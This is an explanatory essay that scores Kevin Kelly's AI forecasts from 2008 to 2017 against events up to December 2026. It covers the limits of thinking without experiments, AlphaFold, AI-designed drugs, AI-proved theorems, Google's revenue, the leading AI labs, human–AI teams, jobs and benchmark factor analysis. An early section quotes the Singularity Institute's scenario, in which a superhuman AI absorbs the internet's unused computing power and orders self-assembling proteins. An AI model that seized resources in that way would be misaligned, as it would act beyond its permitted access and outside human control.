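# Kevin Kelly's AI forecasts, 2008 to 2026, scored against events

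## The 2008 essay "Thinkism": can intelligence make discoveries without experiments?

Kevin Kelly is an American technology writer who helped launch the magazine *Wired* in 1993 and was its executive editor until January 1999, according to the biography printed with Kelly (2014), *The Technium*, on the website Edge. He has made public claims about artificial intelligence for almost two decades, mostly in four texts. The earliest is the essay *Thinkism*, which he posted on his blog, The Technium, on 29 September 2008. A *Wired* article followed in 2014, the book *The Inevitable* in 2016, and the essay "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" in 2017. That essay first ran in Backchannel, according to *The AI Cargo Cult*, a notice from Long Now, an organisation Kelly co-founded.

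Much of this writing concerns the intelligence explosion, a supposed process in which an AI designs a smarter AI, which designs a smarter one, and so on. The Singularity is the point at which such machines would make progress too fast for people to foresee what follows. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, its best-known proponent, compared it to the event horizon of a black hole in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), a reply to an earlier essay by Kelly. Nothing becomes infinite at an event horizon, but an outside observer has trouble seeing past it.

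Each of Kelly's claims gets one of five verdicts based on events up to December 2026: right, partly right, wrong, open (not yet due or decided) or too vague to score. A calibration score compares a forecaster's stated probabilities with how often the predicted events happened. Nobody can calculate one for Kelly because he gave no probabilities, using phrases such as "current bet" and "very possible" instead.

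### The day after

At the start of *Thinkism*, Kelly concedes that he sees nothing in the universe or the human mind that would prevent people from building a machine as smart as themselves, and probably one that is smarter. He thinks it may well arrive in 2045, the latest date that believers in the Singularity gave for it, or long before, and he bet that Google would build it. He disagrees with them about what would happen next. He imagines a real smarter-than-human AI appearing on the web on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and predicts that "not much" would happen the next day.

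The Singularity Institute, a group that worked on preparing for such machines, gave the opposite answer in a scenario that Kelly quotes at length. In it, the AI absorbs the internet's unused computing power within hours. It spends a few more hours solving the protein folding problem for artificial proteins, which means working out what shape a newly invented chain of amino acids will take. It then emails rush orders to a dozen online laboratories. Two days later FedEx delivers a set of proteins that, once mixed, assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology. Cures for cancer, heart disease and death would follow within a few years, soon enough for Kurzweil, who was taking 250 pills a day in the hope of living to see them.

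Kelly calls the mistake in this story thinkism, the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, without experiments and work in the world. He thought the institute had revealed this belief when it remarked that even humans could probably overcome the remaining difficulties if they had hundreds of years to think. He begins his case against thinkism by distinguishing intelligence from work. Even if we know how to reason about a cell, somebody still has to do the work of finding out what it does.

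Kelly argues that intelligence alone cannot make discoveries from existing research. A machine that read every scientific paper in existence would still not know how the human body works, because the papers don't contain all the facts it needs. "Thinking about the potential data will not yield the correct data," he writes. New facts come from experiments, which can go only as fast as the processes they study. Cell metabolism is slow and cannot be sped up, so experiments on living organisms take days, months or years. Particle physics needs a collider, and even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without one.

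Kelly expected fast simulations of cells to come, but he argued that they would not remove the need for slow experiments. A model of a cell may be wrong, and it can only be checked against a real cell, which also takes calendar time. He concluded that no instant discoveries will arrive "the minute, hour, day or year" a smarter-than-human AI appears.

Kelly is claiming that there is a limit to how fast discovery can go, which is a milder claim than the essay's tone suggests. He also writes that a super AI will undoubtedly accelerate science, and he hopes significantly. He never puts a number on the limit. His argument would still hold if an AI cured cancer in eight years instead of eighty, and most people would say that had transformed the world.

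Kelly's site changed its copy of the essay on 21 November 2025, but he did not improve his forecast after the fact. The argument is the same in an older copy of The Technium's *Thinkism*, and the differences are corrected slips such as "thinking along" for "thinking alone".

### How far can testing speed up?

A little arithmetic, which Kelly does not use, shows how strong his point could be. Let a research project need H years of thinking and E years of testing, one after the other. If an AI thinks s times faster than people, the project takes

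H/s + E

years. However large s becomes, the total never drops below E. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. A ten-year project with six years of thinking in it shrinks to four years at best, a speed-up of 2.5 times. If thinking makes up only one year of the ten (and Kelly did suggest that it might be a small part of science), then infinite intelligence saves one year.

So anyone defending the fast scenario has to argue against E. The longest published attempt is *Think Twice*, an essay published anonymously on a blog on 31 January 2013. It examines how much evidence a given mind needs to reach a given conclusion, and whether experiments can go faster than people are used to.

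The writer's best material on evidence is historical. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet no one is known to have flown in one before 1783. Craftsmen had lenses at least 2,700 years ago, but no one saw a cell through a microscope until the seventeenth century. In both cases the necessary facts were available for centuries before anyone combined them. People can also infer a lot from very little information when their brains suit the task. In one study, half the respondents recognised Napoleon in a portrait of six by seven pixels. A better mind might therefore need ten experiments where a human team needs a thousand.

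Kelly's critic lists four ways to speed up laboratory work: run each experiment faster, use less material, run many experiments side by side, and start with the informative ones. Robots were already doing some of this in 2013, when one machine tested 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. The critic also cites the Second World War as evidence that effort alone can raise the pace, since radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all arrived within about six years.

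To see how much of E this removes, we can split E into rounds. In each round, scientists run a batch of experiments and use the results to design the next batch. If a project needs r rounds and each takes time d, then E is roughly r × d. Robots working in parallel may reduce r by making each batch bigger, and better choices of experiments may reduce it too. Neither shortens d when the experiment consists of waiting to see whether a patient gets worse. Kelly's critic says d might also shrink, because chemists could build reaction networks that imitate a cell and run faster than it does. But somebody would have to check the imitation against a cell, and *Think Twice* later concedes that real, physical experiments will have to verify the models.

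The reply is weakest where it relies on raw speed. Its writer imagines a mind running ten million times faster than a human one and finds it absurd that this would make little difference to science. A twelve-week drug trial would feel like 2.3 million years to such a mind, which could do a good deal of planning in that time, but the trial would still take twelve weeks.

Readers found the same weakness when the writer posted a link to *Think Twice* on the forum LessWrong. One largely sympathetic reader pointed out that particle accelerators have no equivalent of the steady doubling in computer chips, and that as a civilisation speeds up, its slowest parts will hold back the rest. Another thought the essay had overlooked the useful gains a machine could make without new experiments, by combining far more existing data than people can. A reader of Kelly's reissue of *Thinkism* on the newsletter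 platform Substack made a related point about "digital twins", detailed computer models of economies, organisms or galaxies, arguing that once a model contains enough of reality, experimenting on it is thinking.

The two sides disagree about less than either essay suggests. Both accept that intelligence speeds up science and that models need testing. They disagree about how many rounds of slow testing are needed to get from present knowledge to a given goal, and about how much can be learned from existing data. Neither question has a general answer, but events since 2008 have settled both for particular fields.

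### Proteins: the hours and the decades

One step of the scenario that Kelly mocked has largely happened. In 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, entered its program AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The program's median score was 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of the laboratory measurements. Two years later DeepMind released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, the great majority of which no laboratory had examined.

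AlphaFold is a narrow AI, built for one kind of task, and it works by computation alone. It takes a protein's sequence of amino acids and looks up related sequences from other species. Two positions in the chain that tend to mutate together probably touch in the folded protein, since a change in one has to make up for a change in the other. A neural network turns these hints into three-dimensional coordinates, usually within minutes or hours.

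DeepMind's network relied on earlier experiments, so it is weaker evidence against Kelly's sentence about potential data than it first appears. It calculated facts that people would otherwise have had to measure, but DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, which biologists had been filling since 1971. Many of those structures had taken months or years of laboratory work. The sequences it compares also came from laboratories, and showing that it worked required measurements it had not been given.

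The evidence supports the LessWrong reader who saw unused value in existing data. Kelly's claim that reading cannot replace missing data is **partly right**. He underestimated how far a machine can extend a large body of measurements to cases nobody has measured, but he was right that it needs the measurements first. Nothing like the Protein Data Bank exists for most of what goes on in a living body.

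The next step in the scenario was to design artificial proteins and order them by post. Researchers now do this routinely. David Baker of the University of Washington shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two of AlphaFold's developers; his share was for designing proteins that do not occur in nature. His group still has to make the proteins it designs and test which ones work. The Singularity Institute's AI also had its proteins made, so the scenario did not rely on thought alone. But it assumed that r equals one and that the first parcel from FedEx would contain a working device.

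### Drugs: a trial takes as long as it takes

Kelly himself used medicine as an example, and drug development divides clearly into thinking and waiting. The best-documented case is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI software to choose a protein to target and then to design a molecule against it. It took about 18 months to get from choosing the target to having a candidate ready for safety studies, a process that more often takes the industry several years.

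Testing the drug in people took years. Trials began in the early 2020s, and the first results on whether it helps patients came out in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. In that trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more at the end than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 less. The result is encouraging, but the groups were small and the trial was designed mainly to test safety. Larger trials for this disease usually follow patients for a year, because the lungs decline slowly and a shorter trial could miss the difference. By June 2025 the project was about six years old, and regulators had not yet approved any drug designed by generative AI.

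Intelligence had little to do with the delay. A smarter designer might have found a better molecule in 18 days, but the trial would still have taken 12 weeks. Recruiting 7,000 patients instead of 71 would have made the answer more certain but no quicker. Kelly's claim that experiments on living organisms take calendar time is **right** so far. It could still be undermined if a model of the human body became so reliable that regulators would accept it in place of a trial, which is the digital-twin argument taken to its conclusion.

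A discovery from September 2026 shows the same split on a smaller scale. The AI company Anthropic had about 950 agents (copies of its model Claude, working on their own) search DNA databases for 21 hours. They found a new system of enzymes resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists have adapted to edit genes. The agents did about 20,000 hours of searching in less than a day, using sequences that laboratories had already gathered. In early October, nobody yet knew what the enzymes do.

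It is also unclear who found them first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had already said that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them, as *The New York Times* reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If Mestre is right, the case is a weaker example of machine discovery. Either way, researchers must still wait for laboratory experiments to show what the enzymes do.

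### Mathematics: no laboratory, no wait

*Thinkism* does not mention mathematics, which is an odd gap in an essay about whether thinking can produce discoveries. Mathematicians don't need cells or colliders, and whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on the physical world. In the terms used above, E is close to zero. Computers can even verify every step of a proof if it is written in a language called Lean. If Kelly's reasoning is sound, a superhuman thinker should make especially fast progress in mathematics.

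In mid-2025, AI systems made headlines by winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which put them level with the world's best secondary-school pupils. djbinder wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) that by the start of December 2026, AIs, or people with heavy help from AI, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

The speed of individual results is just as relevant to Kelly's claim. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classes 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. Only 78 of the 372 (21%) are counterexamples, so the model was mostly not disproving false conjectures by brute-force search. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. The model had tried some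 4,000 problems and failed at more than nine in ten, which shows that thinking has limits even where no experiments are needed.

The most famous of the new proofs settles the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that every non-trivial zero of the zeta function has real part one half. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and announced the proof on 20 November 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the argument fills more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge published millions of lines of Lean code to verify it. No human referee could check that by hand in a reasonable time, but a computer can, so AI and computers sped up both the reasoning and the checking.

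Kelly's forecast that "not much" would happen on the day after a smarter-than-human AI appears is **open**. Today's models beat people at finding proofs, but no public model outperforms the best people at virtually all mental tasks, so such an AI has not yet appeared. Kelly also wrote, without making any exception, that an intelligence which conducts no experiments "can have thoughts but not results". That is **wrong** for mathematics, because a theorem is a result and models have proved hundreds of them with a few hours' thought each.

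Kelly could answer that he meant results in the world, since his next sentence is about solving the world's problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives him some support. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he had no doubt that some would come once the relevant mathematicians understood the new ideas. People having to read the proofs is another slow step between the thought and its effects, one that Kelly did not list. Aaronson noted that people could also hand the understanding and the applications over to AI models, which might shorten this delay as well.

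## The forecasts in Wired (2014) and The Inevitable (2016)

*Thinkism* is mostly about what AI would not do, but six years later Kelly predicted what it would do, in "The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World", which *Wired* published on 27 October 2014. Wladawsky-Berger (2014), a former IBM executive who shared Kelly's view of AI as a tool, quotes his prediction that AI would be "supremely boring", a utility that companies would draw from the cloud as they draw electricity from the grid. Kelly expected neither a superintelligence nor the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

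Kelly reworked the article for "Cognifying", the second chapter of *The Inevitable*. Cognifying is his word for adding AI to existing products and services. In a TED talk, *How AI Can Bring On a Second Industrial Revolution*, he says somebody can now add AI to an electric pump to make a smart pump, much as a farmer once added electricity to a hand pump to make an electric one.

### Chips, data and algorithms

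AI had disappointed its backers for decades, so Kelly had to explain why this time would be different. The book excerpt *Wired Magazine Co-Founder Talks Major Artificial Intelligence Breakthroughs* (2016) sets out his three causes in full. The first is cheap parallel chips. A neural network consists of many simple units that have to be calculated together. Ordinary processors did one calculation at a time, but graphics chips, built for video games, could do many at once. In 2009 Andrew Ng's team at Stanford found that a cluster of graphics chips could train a network with 100 million parameters (adjustable connection strengths) in a day instead of several weeks.

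The second cause is the vast amount of online data that a network can learn from. The third is better algorithms, above all Geoffrey Hinton's 2006 method for training networks with many layers. Kelly concluded that AI would keep improving as long as these trends continued, and he was **right**. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, has a trillion parameters, ten thousand times as many as Ng's example.

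The three causes probably did not matter equally. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* points out that IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 using a variant of a 20-year-old algorithm but documents updated only a year before. Google's 2014 image recogniser used a 25-year-old algorithm and a set of images that had been available for four years. Judging by these examples, researchers were waiting for data. Faster chips and more labelled examples soon let researchers train deep networks without Hinton's method.

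Kelly did not foresee the most important algorithm of the next decade, the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer, Parmar and colleagues at Google introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). For each word i in a passage, a transformer calculates a score s for the relevance of every word j. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and then replaces the word's numerical representation with a weighted average:

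new representation of word i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

Here vⱼ is the information that word j contributes. Earlier language networks mostly read one word after another, so they made little use of parallel chips. During training, a transformer can process every word of a passage at once, which let researchers use Kelly's first breakthrough on text.

Kelly also did not foresee that large language models would learn by predicting the next word, which needs no human labelling, so almost any text can be used. He listed Wikipedia among the sources AI learns from, but he expected each system to specialize in one kind of work. Predicting all kinds of text produced single systems that could translate, write code and hold a conversation. His remark that deep learning alone could not generate complex logical thinking is **wrong**, because the models that proved hundreds of theorems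 in 2026 are deep neural networks.

### Google: search or AI?

In 2014, Kelly thought Google was using everyone's searches to train an AI, while most people assumed it was using AI to improve its search engine. He predicted, "By 2024, Google's main product will not be search but AI."

Revenue is the simplest test. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in $350.0 billion in 2024. Search and related advertising brought in $198.1 billion (57%), while Google Cloud, which sells AI along with storage, computing power and office software, brought in $43.2 billion (12%). The 2014 forecast is **wrong**, even if all cloud revenue is counted as AI revenue.

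The forecast in The Inevitable, which the quotation site Quotewise also preserves, begins "By 2026". Kelly had extended the deadline by two years in the two years since the Wired article, so the predicted event was still a decade away.

This version of the forecast came closer. In the third quarter of 2026, Search brought in $63.35 billion of Alphabet's $127.58 billion in revenue, just under half, and Cloud brought in $30.71 billion, or 24%, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Search revenue had grown 12% in a year and Cloud revenue 103%. If both kept growing at those rates, Cloud would overtake Search around the end of 2027, though few businesses of that size double again after doubling once.

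Search has also changed. In May 2026 Google announced that it was turning search into an AI-first interface, as Tech Brew's *Google it (while you still can)* reported. By July, in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), was describing AI-written summaries and a chat mode as parts of a single search experience. He later said that AI had helped push growth in search queries to its highest rate in five years. The 2026 forecast is therefore **partly right**, because Google's main product is now an AI product, but it is still search, and AI has increased its use.

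Kelly's 2008 bet that Google would build a smarter-than-human AI is still **open**. In The Technium, he bet on Google over Apple, IBM and "two unknown guys in a garage". Google is among the leaders, but so are two companies that did not exist in 2008.

### An oligarchy, but not for his reason

Kelly also expected very few companies to control the AI business. He predicted "an oligarchy of two or three large, general-purpose cloud-based commercial intelligences", but gave no deadline. *Our machine masters*, a *New York Times* column reprinted in *Business Standard*, picked out the line as a warning about power.

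At the end of 2026 the strongest public models come from three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. That is a good result for a forecast made before two of them were founded. It is harder to say that the three rule, because open-weight models, which anybody can download and run on their own computers, are not far behind. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used benchmark scores to calculate that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed models by about three months on 3 December. The gap may be wider in some fields. Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put it at about half a year for cybersecurity. Customers can therefore get a model only months behind the best for the price of running it, which limits the three companies' power over them. The outcome is **partly right**.

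Kelly made a separate claim about the mechanism, which he described as a loop in which more people using an AI makes it smarter, and a smarter AI attracts more users, until no newcomer can catch up. He had already described this loop in a short 2009 essay, *A New Kind of Mind*, with Google as the example.

Kelly's mechanism is **wrong** as an explanation of who would lead. It implied that Google would be unbeatable, because Google had billions of searches a day, and Google's own researchers also invented the transformer. But OpenAI, which started in December 2015 with no users, trained its early language models mainly on text that anyone could collect from the web. When it released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had to hurry to catch up. Anthropic started even later, in 2021, and released its first public model in 2023.

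An AI company can learn from its users' ratings and corrections, but money looks more like the barrier that has kept the top group small. Alphabet spent a record $51.4 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, and its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). The loop in the 2009 essay includes a step in which a smarter AI earns more money and the money makes it smarter. That step has held up better than the part about clicks.

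### Specialists and startups

Kelly's next forecast sits awkwardly beside the oligarchy of general-purpose machines. Within ten years, he wrote, "99 percent of the artificial intelligence that you will interact with, directly or indirectly," would consist of "supersmart specialists". History of Information's *Three Breakthroughs that Finally Unleased AI on the World* quotes the examples he had in mind: software that could translate any language but do little else, or drive a car but not converse. (He used the figure of 99 percent again in a 2026 forecast.)

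Kelly could reconcile the two forecasts by saying that a few general systems would power many specialised products. Many companies now build on other firms' models in this way. But a legal assistant built on a large language model can still write a poem or fix a spreadsheet unless its maker restricts it, so it is not the kind of specialist he described.

The forecast's deadline was October 2024, and whether it came true depends on what counts as an interaction. If someone's phone ranks, filters or recommends 500 things in a day and its owner asks a chatbot five questions, general-purpose AI accounts for about 1% of the total, as Kelly predicted. If we count only the AI that people knowingly use, he was far off. ChatGPT alone had more than 200 million weekly users by August 2024, and Google's Gemini app has since reached a billion. The forecast is **partly right** because Kelly wrote "directly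 or indirectly" and narrow AI still does most of the work people don't see. The discussion of his 2017 essay covers whether general systems also beat specialists at their own tasks.

Kelly wrote that the business plans of the next 10,000 startups would be "Take X and add AI". This line, his best known, was as much advice as a forecast. It was wrong if taken literally, since founders surely started 10,000 companies within a year or two and most had nothing to do with AI. But it was **right** about the direction of business. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* counted 1,812 newly funded AI companies in 2023, 41% more than in 2022. At 1,812 a year, reaching 10,000 would take five and a half years.

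Kelly was also right that startups would buy AI and pay according to use. In the TED talk he noted that Google already sold it to anyone at six cents for a hundred requests. Startups now buy access to language models in much the same way, but pay by the amount of text.

### People plus machines

Kelly expected these systems to work with people. His evidence came from freestyle chess, in which people, programs and mixed teams can all compete. Garry Kasparov had pioneered the mixed team, or centaur, after losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. In a 2014 freestyle championship, centaurs won 53 games and unaided programs won 42. The best chess player of the day, a team called Intagrand, consisted of several people and several programs. Kelly reasoned that if AI could make people better at chess, it could also make them better pilots, doctors, judges and teachers.

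A person on such a team adds something only by overruling the program. Assuming that one side is right each time and that all mistakes are equally serious, overruling helps if the person is right in more than half of the disagreements and hurts if the share is below half. That share falls as programs improve. The strongest engine, Stockfish, now has a rating of over 3,600 on computer lists, while the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but with a gap of that size, Carlsen would be expected to score about one point in 75 games.

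The international correspondence chess federation lets players compete as centaurs, consulting engines and taking days to think, yet nearly every game in its recent world championship finals has ended in a draw. A skilled person with an engine can rarely find a winning idea that the opponent's engine has missed.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested the idea more widely in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. Teams tended to gain when the person was the stronger partner and to lose when the AI was, and they did better at creating things than at making decisions. Most of the experiments used older AI systems and gave people little practice with them, so a well-trained team might do better.

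In the TED talk Kelly extended his claim to medicine, saying that a doctor and an AI together made the best diagnostician. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo, Hom and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those who could not had 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The study used only six written cases, which differ from work on a hospital ward, and the researchers knew better than most of the doctors how to question the model. Still, the doctors who could use GPT-4 often did not follow its answers, even though it diagnosed the cases more accurately than they did.

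Kelly's claim is partly right. AI usually makes people better at their work, but he was wrong to expect that a person working with an AI would always outperform the AI alone.

### Watson and the worry-free machine

The medical AI in Kelly's article is Watson, the *Jeopardy!* winner that IBM was adapting for hospitals. Kelly quoted Alan Greene, chief medical officer of the startup Scanadu, who expected that something like Watson would soon be the world's best diagnostician.

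Kelly's forecast that Watson would be the model for medical AI is **wrong**. The MD Anderson cancer centre in Texas spent $62 million on a Watson project and shelved it without using it on patients. Ross and Swetlitz (2018) reported in *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments*, citing internal documents, that IBM had trained its cancer adviser on a small number of invented cases instead of real patients' records. Kelly himself said that an AI needs a great deal of data, which this one lacked. IBM sold most of its Watson health business to an investment firm in 2022.

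Greene also made a longer-term prediction, which Kelly kept in the book, that a child born then would rarely need to see a doctor for a diagnosis by adulthood. This forecast is **open** until the early 2030s. GPT-4's score makes it more plausible than Watson's record did, though a patient may still need a doctor for the examination, tests and prescription.

Kelly predicted that the most expensive AI services would "likely be advertised as consciousness-free", because self-awareness would distract a machine from its work. In his example, a hospital would want a Watson that never wondered whether it should have majored in English. He set no date, so the forecast is **open**, but no leading company sells its models this way. In *Exploring model welfare* (2025), Anthropic instead announced research into whether its models might have experiences that matter morally. Mustafa Suleyman, the head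 of Microsoft's AI division, took a position closer to Kelly's in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025), which urged companies to avoid building AI that even seems conscious.

### Robots and jobs

"Cognifying" adds mostly material about work to the 2014 article, much of it from an earlier *Wired* piece, *Better Than Human* (Kelly, 2012). That piece predicted that automation would replace 70 percent of existing occupations before the end of the century, and the book keeps the figure (reading notes in sive.rs, *The Inevitable*). Kelly's precedent was farming, which employed 70 percent of American workers two hundred years ago and now employs about 1 percent.

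The claim is **open**, with more than seventy years to run, but it goes further than the precedent supports. Farming shrank enormously as an occupation, but farmers still exist. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, James Bessen (2016) found that only one of some 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator, had disappeared mainly because of automation. Machines usually take over some of an occupation's tasks and leave the rest.

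Kelly expected automation to advance first in physical work. He described robots moving from assembly lines to warehouses, orchards and office cleaning while software spread through white-collar jobs. His main example was Baxter, a $22,000 robot that a worker could train by moving its arms, which he compared to the first personal computers. Baxter's maker, Rethink Robotics, closed in 2018.

Automation of office work has moved faster. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Kelly had warned that machines would take over the rote tasks of doctors, lawyers, architects, reporters and "even" programmers, and he was **right**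 about programmers at least.

He was optimistic about what would come next, and said in the TED talk that robots would produce more jobs than they took. The book lists seven stages of robot replacement, which include discovering that one's new job is more interesting and pays more. The blog post *The seven stages of denial (that a robot will take your job)* reprints the list.

Call centres offer an early test. Revelio Labs (2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, found that worldwide employment had fallen 5.3% from its peak in December 2023. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay, which is the opposite of Kelly's sixth stage. But the decline is small, AI may not be its only cause, and the Philippine industry reported adding about 60,000 workers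 in 2025. One industry cannot show whether AI creates more jobs than it destroys, so that forecast is **open**.

Kelly also wrote that people would be paid according to how well they worked with robots. PwC's *2025 Global AI Jobs Barometer* found that jobs requiring AI skills paid 56% more than similar jobs that did not. The claim is **partly right** for now, because some of those jobs involve building AI rather than working alongside it. His companion forecast, that "ninety percent of your coworkers will be unseen machines", is **too vague to score** because it doesn't say what counts as a coworker. Nobody has reached 90% unless AI agents count, in which case the researchers who ran 950 Claude agents at once easily passed it.

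Kelly told his TED audience that robots would take any work that can be measured by its efficiency, and that people would gravitate to science, art and exploration, which are full of failed attempts. This is **wrong** for mathematics, where OpenAI's model could fail thousands of times because each failure cost so little.

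## The 2017 essay "The Myth of a Superhuman AI"

People at Kelly's talks kept asking him whether AI would become so much smarter than they were that it would take their jobs and drive humanity extinct. He answered in 2017 with a long essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, which is on his blog, The Technium. In it he attacked the idea of a smarter-than-human machine. In 2008 he had accepted that people could build one and disputed only what would happen next.

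Kelly made five claims: intelligence has many dimensions, no mind is general-purpose, human-like thought is costly to reproduce in other materials, intelligence has limits, and intelligence is only one factor in progress.

### Is "smarter than humans" meaningless?

Kelly objected to charts like the one in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which draw intelligence as a single line from a small animal up to a genius and beyond. He compared the line to the old ladder of evolution, with fish below mammals and mammals below people. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is dim in most other ways. Kelly expected AI to be similarly lopsided and concluded that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept".

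Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied to the essay in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. Playing centre field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. He argued that it makes perfect sense to call major-league centre fielders better players than him, because every one of them is far better at all of these skills.

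The point can be put more exactly. Suppose mind A scores a₁, a₂, … aₙ on n skills and mind B scores b₁, b₂, … bₙ. If aᵢ is at least as high as bᵢ for every skill, then

Σ wᵢaᵢ ≥ Σ wᵢbᵢ for any weights wᵢ ≥ 0

and A comes out ahead (or level) however much importance we give to each skill. The weights matter only when each mind is better at something.

By that strict test, people aren't smarter than squirrels, because squirrels are better at remembering where they buried their acorns. The usual definition of superintelligence is looser and requires only that an AI beat the best people at virtually all mental tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that any such overall ranking is arbitrary. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are too many possible goals and environments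 to list and weight neutrally, so two equally plausible scoring systems could give the same machine very different scores. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others.

Their argument weakens as a machine outperforms people at more tasks. If it trails them at only a handful, few sensible ways of weighting the tasks will rank it below them. A reader of Felten's post raised what may be a harder problem, that we know which skills make up a centre fielder's ability but have no agreed list for intelligence.

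Researchers can check whether AI test scores behave like a single quantity by using factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that would explain why models that do well on one test also do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives a typical figure of 40–60% for human tests. AI models therefore look more one-dimensional than people do, which is some evidence against Kelly's claim that intelligence is not a single dimension.

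Part of this pattern is progress, since newer models tend to be better at everything. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve of a leaderboard's benchmarks. The main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and for 59.6% after Zhu adjusted for release dates, though the sample was too small to pin down the size of the drop. Zhu also predicted scores on benchmarks of paid work from the other benchmarks. A single average explained 77% of the variation and three factors explained 81%, so one number captures most but not all of the differences between models.

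*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes an analysis that named the second dimension "Claudiness", because Claude models tend to be strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics. Krakauer found that the main factor's share fell from 92% to 64% once models trained to reason step by step arrived in late 2024, but that last group contained only four models.

All these studies compare models with other models, so they can't show how a model's abilities compare with a person's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel do compare the two, though with examples instead of measurements. AI systems struggle with things most people find effortless, such as reliably making sense of an everyday scene or handling objects deftly. Yet machines can also do some things in a fraction of a second that no person can do at all.

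Kelly is **right** that intelligence has many dimensions, since AI systems are far ahead of people at some mental tasks and still behind them at others. His conclusion that "smarter than humans" is meaningless is **wrong**, for the reason Felten gave.

### Can a generalist beat the specialists?

Kelly's second claim applies to people as well as machines. In *Call Them Artificial Aliens*, Kelly (2015) had already written that human thinking is "only one species of thinking", and in the 2017 essay he placed it in a corner of the space of possible minds. He added the engineering maxim that nobody can optimise every dimension, so every design involves trade-offs. He argued that a mind built like a Swiss army knife would do many things passably but none very well, and that specialised agents would always beat it.

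The maxim holds for two designs with the same budget. But a large general-purpose model can beat a small specialized one, because a company that sells one model to hundreds of millions of people can spend far more on it than the maker of a translation program can, and because what a model learns from one kind of text often helps it with another.

This has happened in several fields. In 2014 Kelly gave translation as one of his examples of a specialist's job. Ten years later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model, was among the top systems for most of the language pairs in the field's annual contest. In mathematics, DeepMind tested two specialized systems on the 2024 Olympiad problems. They solved four of the six, but people first had to translate the questions into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. The following year a version of Gemini, DeepMind's general model, read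 the questions in ordinary English and solved five of six within the students' time limit.

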